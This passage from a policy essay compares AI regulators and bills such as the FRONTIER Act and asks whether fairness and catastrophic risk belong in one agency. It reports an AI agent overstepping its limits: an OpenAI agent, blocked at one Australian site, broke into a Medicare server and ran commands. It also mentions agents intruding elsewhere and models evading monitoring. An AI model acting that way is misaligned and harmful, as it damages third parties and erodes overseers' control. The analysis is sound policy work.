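In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. The department wanted the institute to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and address known ones. NIST already worked on fairness. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists the management of harmful bias as one of seven features of trustworthy AI.

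Like its British partner, the American institute turned towards security work before any new government told it to. In November 2024, under President Joe Biden, it set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to test models for national security risks.

Soon after taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had included protections for civil liberties. In March Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement. It no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security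 as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to focus on risks it could demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its Framework.

These instructions went further than Kyle's. He removed a subject from one institute's remit and pointed, if weakly, to other work in his department. The Trump administration also told the institute's parent body, NIST, to cut back, so fairness research was less likely to continue elsewhere in NIST. Other federal and state agencies could still enforce discrimination law, but they would have less technical help from the country's standards body.

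CAISI still tests for some kinds of bias. The Action Plan asked it to check Chinese models for signs of censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as the American models in its comparison. To measure this, its staff had to decide what counted as a misleading narrative, the same kind of contested judgement that makes fairness testing awkward. CAISI evidently has the skill to measure slanted answers, but the administration has chosen which kind of slant it should look for.

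In 2026 CAISI became the main federal partner for voluntary reviews of frontier models, under agreements with developers. A narrow remit may make such agreements easier to reach, because test results showing discrimination could help people sue the developer. But no published evidence shows that developers asked for a narrow remit. Several bills in Congress would also give the centre new powers that could make developers' consent less important.

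### Does a narrow remit help an institute survive?

The British institute has served under three prime ministers, and its findings still reach the top of government. On 30 November 2026 it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and the same day Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on human control of AI (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). An institute that ministers associated with arguments about free speech might have found it harder to get its findings to that level.

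But the timing does not fit the argument well. The only change of party came in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives. The institute kept its broad remit then, and ministers narrowed it seven months later. Burnham belongs to the same party as his predecessor, Keir Starmer, so his arrival was an easier test than a change of party.

The American case gives the argument more support. A new president hostile to his predecessor's AI policy kept the institute, with a narrower remit and a new name. Without those changes, Lutnick might have closed it. American policy may also have influenced the British decision. Meyer saw Kyle's announcement as part of a British effort to keep in step with Trump, since it came days after both countries had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Kyle gave no such reason. If Meyer is right, the decision had more to do with diplomacy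 than with a shortage of time for other work.

The claim that a narrow remit builds expertise is more persuasive for some subjects than for others. To judge whether an employer has broken discrimination law, the institute would need lawyers and access to the employer's records. A regulator already has both, and neither has much to do with testing frontier models. Testing a model for bias is closer to the institute's existing work. In the CV project, researchers gave models many slightly varied prompts and compared the answers, much as the institute's researchers do when they test requests for help with crime. They could add bias tests to the existing programme at a fairly modest cost, at least for the technical part.

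Someone would still have to choose the measure of fairness for such tests. The institute could leave that choice to the equality regulator and report the results on several measures. Ministers could then keep the institute out of the dispute and still get the results.

The AI Security Institute's leaders come mostly from national security and AI companies. The institute lists an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a chief scientist and research director whose past employers include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. If a future minister put bias back in the remit, the institute might be slow to take it seriously, as the US Forest Service's foresters were with wildlife.

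### Who was left without protection

Equality and data protection law applied to AI both before and after the institute's renaming, so the charge that ministers abandoned people is easy to overstate. Kyle's letter did not remove any power or duty from the Equality and Human Rights Commission or the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforce those laws. The institute itself had never investigated complaints, awarded compensation or ordered a company to change a product.

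These regulators also have serious weaknesses. At least 13 British regulators have remits relating to AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, an account of a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that no single body coordinates the regulators' work, and that the resulting gaps leave some people with no redress. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The committee also criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

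Most of those gaps existed when the institute's remit still included bias. In 2025 people lost a possible source of evidence. The institute often sees a frontier model before the public does and has the staff to test it thousands of times. If it had found that a model ranked job applicants by race, a regulator could have warned employers before they bought it. The institute's published work before the renaming gives little sign that it was close to providing such a service, so people mainly lost something promised in the founding paper.

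Ministers have legislated on other present-day harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) listed a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. By then he sat in the cabinet, and he said he was working on social harms with Lisa Nandy, another secretary of state. Ministers have taken up harms involving sexual images, children and jobs, and Narayan's speech gave these far more attention than discrimination.

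### What the money and staff figures can show

The institute receives £66 million per financial year, according to its web page. The Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out just over £465,000 in total, or about 0.7 percent of the institute's annual budget. The Challenge was therefore a small substitute. But the comparison exaggerates the gap in British spending on the two missions, because the £66 million also pays for research on persuasion, crime and other present-day harms, and the equality and data protection regulators have separate budgets.

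In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement didn't say what period the money covers, so the annual increase is unknown. The same package included £165 million for protection against biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The package's list of AI security measures included nothing on discrimination.

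The growth in staff is also hard to interpret, and it would be wrong to credit all of it to the narrow remit. The AI Safety Institute (2024) had two dozen researchers in February 2024. It later reported more than 100 technical staff, and Narayan used almost the same figure in October 2026. "Researchers" and "technical staff" may be different groups, and neither figure shows how much of the growth came before the renaming and how much after.

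Comparisons with other countries are harder still. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the American institute in the 2024 budget year, far less than its British counterpart had, but American testers can also use the government's national laboratories. The British institute calls itself a "startup in the government" and recruits heavily from industry. Trump froze federal civilian hiring in January 2025, just before the change of remit, so either could explain any trouble CAISI had recruiting that year. The EU AI Office, whose safety team still covers fundamental rights, can hire only EU citizens.

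None of these bodies has published how many staff worked on bias before and after 2025. Without those figures, the British case meets only part of the test for crowding out. The work on present-day harms lost bias as a subject on the same day that the work on catastrophic risks gained a closer partnership with the national security agencies, and Kyle presented both changes as one decision to focus on the most serious risks. But there is no sign that he moved anyone from fairness to security, and the programme he cut may have been too small to free many people. The new criminal misuse team also worked largely on present-day harms.

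## Incidents that fall under both missions, and the case for one agency

Separate agencies may each see only part of a problem. The same few companies build the models behind both kinds of harm, and investigators often need the same documents and tests to uncover either. Small failures can be early signs of large ones, and engineers who understand frontier models are scarce. These are the best arguments for a joint agency. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, an incident that helps show how much of this case holds up in practice. The break-in did little damage, but it was the kind of behaviour that worries people who study loss of control.

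### Small failures as warnings

Kolt argues that policymakers are responsible for both pressing problems, such as unfair algorithms, and broader, longer-term risks. He calls the most extreme of these risks "algorithmic black swans". Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that is hard to predict, has extreme effects and looks easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples from other fields include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

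His example of a warning is much smaller. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by the chatbot. The answers looked right but were often wrong, and people could generate them faster than the forum could check them. Kolt calls this a "canary in a coalmine", because journalists, business leaders and politicians were likely to start relying on similar systems.

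A small failure is a useful warning only if something much worse could have the same cause. Kolt imagines an AI system that has the goal of saving energy at water treatment plants and does so by cutting off their power. A chatbot that flatters users because they rate flattery highly has the same basic fault. Its developers trained it towards a measure that differs from what people need. But a hiring tool that copies past employers' prejudices is almost no evidence of whether a model could help someone make a virus. The argument is therefore stronger for deception and unauthorised access than for discrimination.

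Two agencies could also pay attention to both missions. Kolt sets out five principles for regulators: anticipate large-scale harm, use a diverse set of strategies, choose ones that can scale up, keep experimenting, and give more weight to worst-case outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. He wants the strategies to be "uncorrelated", so they do not all fail together. A single agency fits the principle of diverse strategies badly, because one mistaken policy or hostile minister could weaken both missions at once.

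In *Bridging the Gap*, the 2021 paper that called the near-term/long-term split "fuzzy", Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that researchers on both sides of the AI debate work together on selected policies while keeping their own views about which risks are most important. They borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same practice for different reasons. For example, people can agree to protect endangered species without agreeing on why species matter. Similarly, someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about loss of control could both support a law that gives inspectors access to models.

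This supports joint projects more than a joint agency. Two groups can back the same inspection law without agreeing on which risk deserves more money, but the head of a joint agency has to decide this in every budget.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian incident began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

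OpenAI later said that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public part of the website, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access.

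| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the website, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
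| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials have all heard about the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected. *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”* (Zheng 郑, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the government had found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information or gone further into Services Australia's network.

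### What three regulators would ask

A privacy regulator would investigate whether the agent had accessed information about identifiable people. Its staff would examine the non-public files, compare OpenAI's account with the server's records, and decide whether anyone was entitled to a warning. If the files contained no personal information, the regulator would probably close the case.

A consumer regulator would ask whether OpenAI had misled its customers about how safely its agents behave, and whether the agents it sells could do the same thing. Investigators would compare the company's advertising with what its staff knew. Their work would be complicated because the agent was not for sale and Services Australia was a victim rather than a customer.

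A regulator of catastrophic risk would be more interested in why a request to research medical spending led to a break-in than in what the agent took. Its engineers might have OpenAI repeat the task with different instructions and safeguards, and search for similar behaviour in other runs. They would also want to know why the company needed up to 54 days to notice.

Much of the evidence is the same, although each regulator would use it differently.

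| Evidence | Privacy regulator | Consumer regulator | Catastrophic-risk regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the agent's actions | Which files it opened | Whether products on sale could do the same | How it came to attack the website |
| Services Australia's server records | Whether OpenAI's account is accurate | Little use | Whether the attack was easy to detect |
| OpenAI's review of past runs | Other leaks of personal information | What the company knew, and when | How often agents exceed their instructions |
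| Advertising and published safety documents | Promises about privacy | Promises about safety | Safeguards the company said it used |
| Failed attempt on the health institute | Little use | Little use | Whether the agent persists when blocked |

Separate agencies might not share a detail like the failed attempt on the health institute. It exposed no data, so a privacy official could reasonably leave it out of a report. But it may be the most important fact in the case for someone studying loss of control, because the agent met a barrier and responded by attacking a different target. Similarly, the test file harmed nobody but showed that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

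Each regulator would also have a respectable reason to leave the case to someone else, since it apparently involved no personal information, deceived customer or large-scale damage. The regulators could not count on a complaint from the victim either. In the Anthropic incidents that the EU AI Office is examining, the company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the two affected organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

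OpenAI's other disclosures strengthen the argument that one fault can produce both kinds of harm. Zheng reports that the company admitted 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users had ended up outside its systems. This privacy harm became public alongside agents' intrusions into other organisations' systems. If separate regulators handled the images and the intrusions, neither would see how often OpenAI's agents crossed boundaries.

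The timeline gives less support to the case for a joint agency. It took 92 days for both Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office to hear about the breach, and for the first 83 of them OpenAI had told no one in the government. Merging regulators would not have shortened those 83 days, but a duty to report might have. If a 15-day deadline like California's had covered this kind of breach and started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

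A merger might not have shortened the remaining nine days either, because the email went to the organisation that ran the website. Services Australia would still have needed to know whom to tell, whether there was one AI regulator or three. The government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach has given it another reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

### The US consumer regulator investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

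In the United States, a consumer regulator has taken up incidents of this kind. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the investigation that summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure therefore cannot have prompted the investigation, but it may have changed what the FTC was looking for.

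On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

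The FTC then demanded testimony on 26 October. An agency spokesperson said the demands went to Anthropic executives and to people at other AI companies, whom the agency did not name. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

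This is the best practical evidence for the argument from shared documents. One set of demands covers most of what the three regulators in the Medicare example would want. Lawsuits against OpenAI have also used consumer law to address both present-day harms and catastrophic risks. A group of state attorneys general sued the company in October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Two weeks earlier, a public interest law group had sued it over the Hugging Face breach, calling the breach an unfair business practice.

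However, the FTC can collect documents without knowing how to evaluate them. It has announced no findings and has not said who will judge whether the companies' safeguards were technically sound.

### How far consumer law reaches into model safety

The FTC is relying on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning important to consumers' choices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes this test and a draft policy from July 2026 that would apply the test to companies that make their AI systems behave in ways consumers would not expect.

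The FTC can act on catastrophic risks when companies deceive customers about them. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot cannot help anyone make a pathogen, but the developer's own tests show that it can. A school that chose the chatbot because of this claim has been misled, and the FTC could act without waiting for an outbreak. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests, could also become evidence of deception.

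On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on preventing unauthorised intrusions. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC can also enforce commitments like these. It would presumably still have to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is harder to show for a pledge to the president than for a claim on a product page.

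Under this route, a developer that says a lot about safety gives the FTC more statements to check, so its lawyers may advise it to say less. Requiring publication, as California's law does, limits that problem.

The ban on unfair practices doesn't depend on what a company has said. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm could meet that test. It would be harder to show that the Medicare breach does, because the FTC would have to identify injured consumers.

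The word "likely" fits catastrophic risk poorly. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to 100,000 deaths would contribute to an average of 100 deaths a year, which most regulators would consider intolerable, yet the disaster would be very unlikely in any given year. In a 2016 data security case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC argued that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if its probability was low. A federal appeals court doubted that reading when it suspended the FTC's order later that year, and it eventually threw the order out for a different reason.

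The FTC's current leaders have taken a narrow view of unfairness. In 2024 the agency banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a tool that could produce fake customer reviews, but it cancelled the ban in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the commissioners found no evidence of substantial injury and held that potential misuse alone does not break the law. They pointed out that almost all tools have legal and illegal uses. By the same reasoning, the FTC could not act against a model simply because it might help someone make a weapon.

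Andrew Ferguson, who opposed the Rytr order as a commissioner, now chairs the FTC and is leading the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two positions are compatible, because in the new cases AI agents actually broke into computer systems. He regards agents as tools whose makers are responsible for the results, and rejects talk of them as independent beings. Consumer law may be stronger than criminal law in these cases. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, partly because the main federal statute applies only when someone accessed a computer intentionally.

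Another limit is that Section 5 does not require developers to get a licence or submit a model for testing before release. If the FTC finds a violation, it can order a company to stop. The statute sets the penalty for breaking a final order at up to $10,000 per violation per day, before adjustment for inflation. An order can change how a company behaves afterwards, which may be why Anthropic warned of design changes, but it is much less useful against a disaster that happens only once.

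The same power might cover discrimination. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst argues for using it against discriminatory AI and for adapting the FTC's approach to data security. He also addresses the objection that "unfairness" in the Act does not include discrimination. If he is right, the FTC already has the legal basis for much work on present-day harms and some on catastrophic risk, though as a joint agency it would be strongly biased towards addressing harm that has already happened.

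### Sharing evidence without a merger

Two agencies can use the same document at the same time, so shared evidence is a weaker argument for a merger than it first appears. A privacy regulator loses nothing by giving a catastrophic-risk regulator the record of an AI agent's actions. Both need legal permission to share, and a merger does not automatically provide it, as the limits on sharing within the European Commission show.

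A single organisation can also fail to pass on what it knows. In late May, OpenAI's staff noticed agents making unauthorised connections, but the people who handled the Hugging Face incident in July did not fully know about those earlier signs, according to Zheng. Carrigan found a similar problem in US agencies whose managers had separated groups with competing goals. A joint AI agency with separate divisions for discrimination and biological weapons could fail to share information about the Medicare agent's unsuccessful first attempt as easily as two agencies could.

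Sharing on request has a serious weakness, though, because the catastrophic-risk regulator can't ask for a record if it doesn't know the incident happened, and the privacy official who holds the record may not see why anyone else would want it. Governments could avoid this by sending every report of an AI incident to all the relevant regulators before anyone decides what kind of incident it is. The United States has taken a step in that direction. Ferguson co-chairs the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. That arrangement connects the FTC to wider security policy without merging it with the bodies that test models, but it depends on the president's support rather than a legal duty to coordinate.

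A joint agency can settle conflicts over what a company should do, an advantage that sharing between separate agencies cannot easily match. A privacy regulator might want OpenAI to delete the files its agent had taken, while a catastrophic-risk regulator might want to preserve them to study the attack. The head of a joint agency could quickly decide to keep a sealed copy. Separate regulators would need a rule about who decides, or OpenAI could face contradictory orders. OpenAI might also have to answer three overlapping demands, each as long as the FTC's.

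But developers may cooperate less with testers whose agency might also investigate them, and this risk extends to outside evaluators. The FTC's investigation reportedly covers METR, a non-profit that OpenAI and Anthropic had asked to assess their incidents independently. Legal powers do not fully solve this problem, because investigators can demand existing documents but cannot make a company commission a frank report. Separate bodies could more easily promise to keep candid safety information out of enforcement cases, though some misconduct would then go unpunished.

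### Which staff can serve both missions

The shortage of staff is a strong argument for a single agency in the case of engineers. Someone who can reconstruct an AI agent's actions from its records can do it for a privacy case or a study of loss of control. Skill in testing safeguards also transfers well, since the methods of the UK AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team would work for requests about nerve agents as well as fraud.

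The case for one agency is weak for most other specialists. A discrimination lawyer knows when a difference in hiring rates is unlawful and what an employer can say in its defence. That knowledge doesn't help them judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a virologist is no better prepared to judge a discrimination case. A joint agency would need to hire both, so a merger would save little.

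Even for engineers, the saving depends on when each mission needs them. Suppose each mission needs four engineers in a busy month and one in a quiet month. Two separate agencies would need eight in total to cover their busy months. If the busy months never coincide, a joint agency could manage with five. But an incident like the Medicare breach makes both missions busy at once, so the joint agency would also need close to eight, minus whatever it saves by having one team read the records for both missions. Sharing staff therefore helps more with routine work than in the emergencies that supporters of a joint agency tend to cite.

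Governments could get much of this benefit from a shared technical unit that works for several regulators. Crowding out would still happen, because in a busy month the unit's director would have to choose whose case to take first. A consumer regulator with a court deadline would be an obvious priority, and the director could keep postponing a study of why an agent attacked a website.

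## Proposals for a separate regulator of catastrophic risk

Several members of the US Congress want to give catastrophic risk its own regulator. The most detailed plan is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would make a new Commerce Department official responsible for frontier models and leave present-day harms to existing agencies, courts and states. A split like this prevents staff from being diverted from one mission to the other, but it protects both missions only if someone still has the power to deal with present-day harms. Some of the plans also involve preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and so could remove protections.

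### The main designs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the work to the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's incidents of concern include loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, but also serious erosion of civil liberties and of healthy labour markets, so testers would have some reason to look beyond catastrophes.

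The same two senators had earlier proposed something close to a joint agency. Their September 2023 framework called for an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could also have held companies liable for breaches of privacy and civil rights.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a government licence, and would let officials block a model only if they proved to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

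California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, relied on private certification. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. This defence was meant to encourage developers to manage severe risks, but it would also have made it harder for people with ordinary injuries to win compensation.

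| Proposal | Risks covered | Who acts | What they could order | Who handles other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Commerce Department and licensed private verifiers | Assessments and temporary suspension of a model | Existing agencies, courts and states |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Severe risks from advanced models, including some social harms | Energy Department | Testing before release | Existing agencies, courts and states |
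| Anthropic's draft | Catastrophic risk | Government, with a court's approval | A block on a model | Existing agencies and states, minus some state laws |
| SB 813, early version | Risks that certifiers agree to address | Private certifiers that the state approves | Conditions for keeping a voluntary certificate | Existing law, with a new defence for certified developers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Both missions | One independent body | Licences and audits | The same body, alongside other enforcers |

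Other members of Congress are working on plans. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October 2026. On 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline for a SAFE AI Act.

Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who works on media and technology policy, also recommended in testimony in Canada that different bodies deal with different harms. This could mean more than two regulators, such as separate ones for privacy, child safety and catastrophic risk. Each could hire the specialists it needed, but there would be even more regulators that could each leave an incident like the Medicare breach to another.

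### Who would run the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would write the rules, license private verifiers and receive incident reports. Larger developers would have greater duties.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
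| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pass to officials a summary of risks from its internal use of models, usually every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

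Large developers would also need a yearly independent audit of whether they had followed their own plans. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general could sue for the penalties, as could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports.

Under the bill, critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. These count even if nobody dies. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as loss of control, the company would have had to report it by 15 August, almost four weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the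 US Commerce Department, and the bill does not define "loss of control" or require officials to warn a foreign victim.

The July bill gives few details about the office behind the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the June draft gave most of these responsibilities to the director of CAISI, the existing US testing centre. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI, and it provides no budget for the new post apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. Trahan's revisions of November 2026 include an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would give the Under Secretary an organisation to run, but it would still need money and engineers. Having a single mission keeps a regulator from losing staff to other work, but doesn't ensure that it has enough staff to do its job.

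### Licensed private verifiers

Much of the expert judgement would come from private companies or non-profits, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would assess developers. Each very large developer would hire a licensed verifier.

The verifier would work in the following steps.

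1. It examines the developer's records, systems and staff, including how the company uses unreleased models internally.
2. It reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months, and recommends corrections.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about them.
4. The verifier has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must include this opinion in a report to the Under Secretary.

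If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary's rules could fill this gap, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time.

This design reduces the shortage of government engineers, because verifiers can pay industry salaries. It also creates a conflict of interest, because developers hire the verifiers and could replace a strict one with a more lenient rival. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Verifiers would therefore have a reason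 to report problems. They would have less to fear from lawsuits, because the bill protects them from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

The bill also requires verifiers to judge adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In the earlier example, a model's small chance of disaster amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year. If a verifier expected the same model to save 1,000 lives a year through medical research, the model could pass.

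The comparison includes every kind of benefit but only catastrophic harm. If the model also gave bad medical advice that killed 50 people a year in separate incidents, those deaths would not count as catastrophic risk. The verifier could ignore them, or perhaps subtract them from the benefits. This may be acceptable when another regulator deals with bad medical advice, but a verifier's approval would be weak evidence that a model was safe for ordinary users.

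### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

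This power is faster than the one in Anthropic's draft because the Secretary can act before going to court. Courts could not normally review an order until it became final. A developer with a good defence might therefore lose several weeks of sales, but officials would not have to persuade a judge while a dangerous model was still running.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these orders would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been in force in June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models if his main reason was fear of an imminent catastrophe. He would have had to use the bill's procedure, with its deadlines and hearing.

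The FTC could still pursue a developer for deceiving customers about safety, but it could not restrict a model because it thought a catastrophe was imminent. The split would therefore limit both the FTC and the new regulator. A joint agency could use whichever power suited an incident, while under this bill lawyers might first argue over which agency had the power to act.

### Testing the definition on three cases

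The new regulator's remit depends on the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. It closely follows the one in California's 2025 law, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and in that incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

- provide help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
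- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Falls in share prices do not count as property damage.

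Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to score loan applications, and the model gives black applicants lower scores than white applicants with the same finances. Thousands of people lose the chance to buy a home. The regulator could do nothing. Even if the applicants' total losses exceeded $1 billion, they would come from many separate decisions, and a refused loan is not obviously damage to property. Discrimination is also not one of the listed acts. Financial regulators could investigate the bank under existing law on equal access to credit, and states could enforce their civil rights laws. A state could probably also require developers to test their models for racial bias, because the bill overrides state rules only on certain subjects connected with frontier safety.

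**A chatbot linked to one suicide.** Suppose an adult dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him for weeks. One death is far below the threshold. Sixty similar deaths in different cities probably wouldn't meet it either, because each would be a separate incident. Encouraging suicide also isn't on the list of acts, unless a court treated it as one of the listed crimes. The family could sue the developer, and the FTC could investigate whether the company had misled customers. States could continue to regulate chatbots used by children.

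State rules for adults are less certain to remain in force. The bill would stop states from making developers report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a phrase that does not mention catastrophes. It might therefore preempt a state law that required developers to report adult suicides, even though the new federal regulator would have no duty to collect those reports. The sponsors probably did not intend this, since the clause's heading refers to frontier AI, but a developer could argue that the wording covers such a law.

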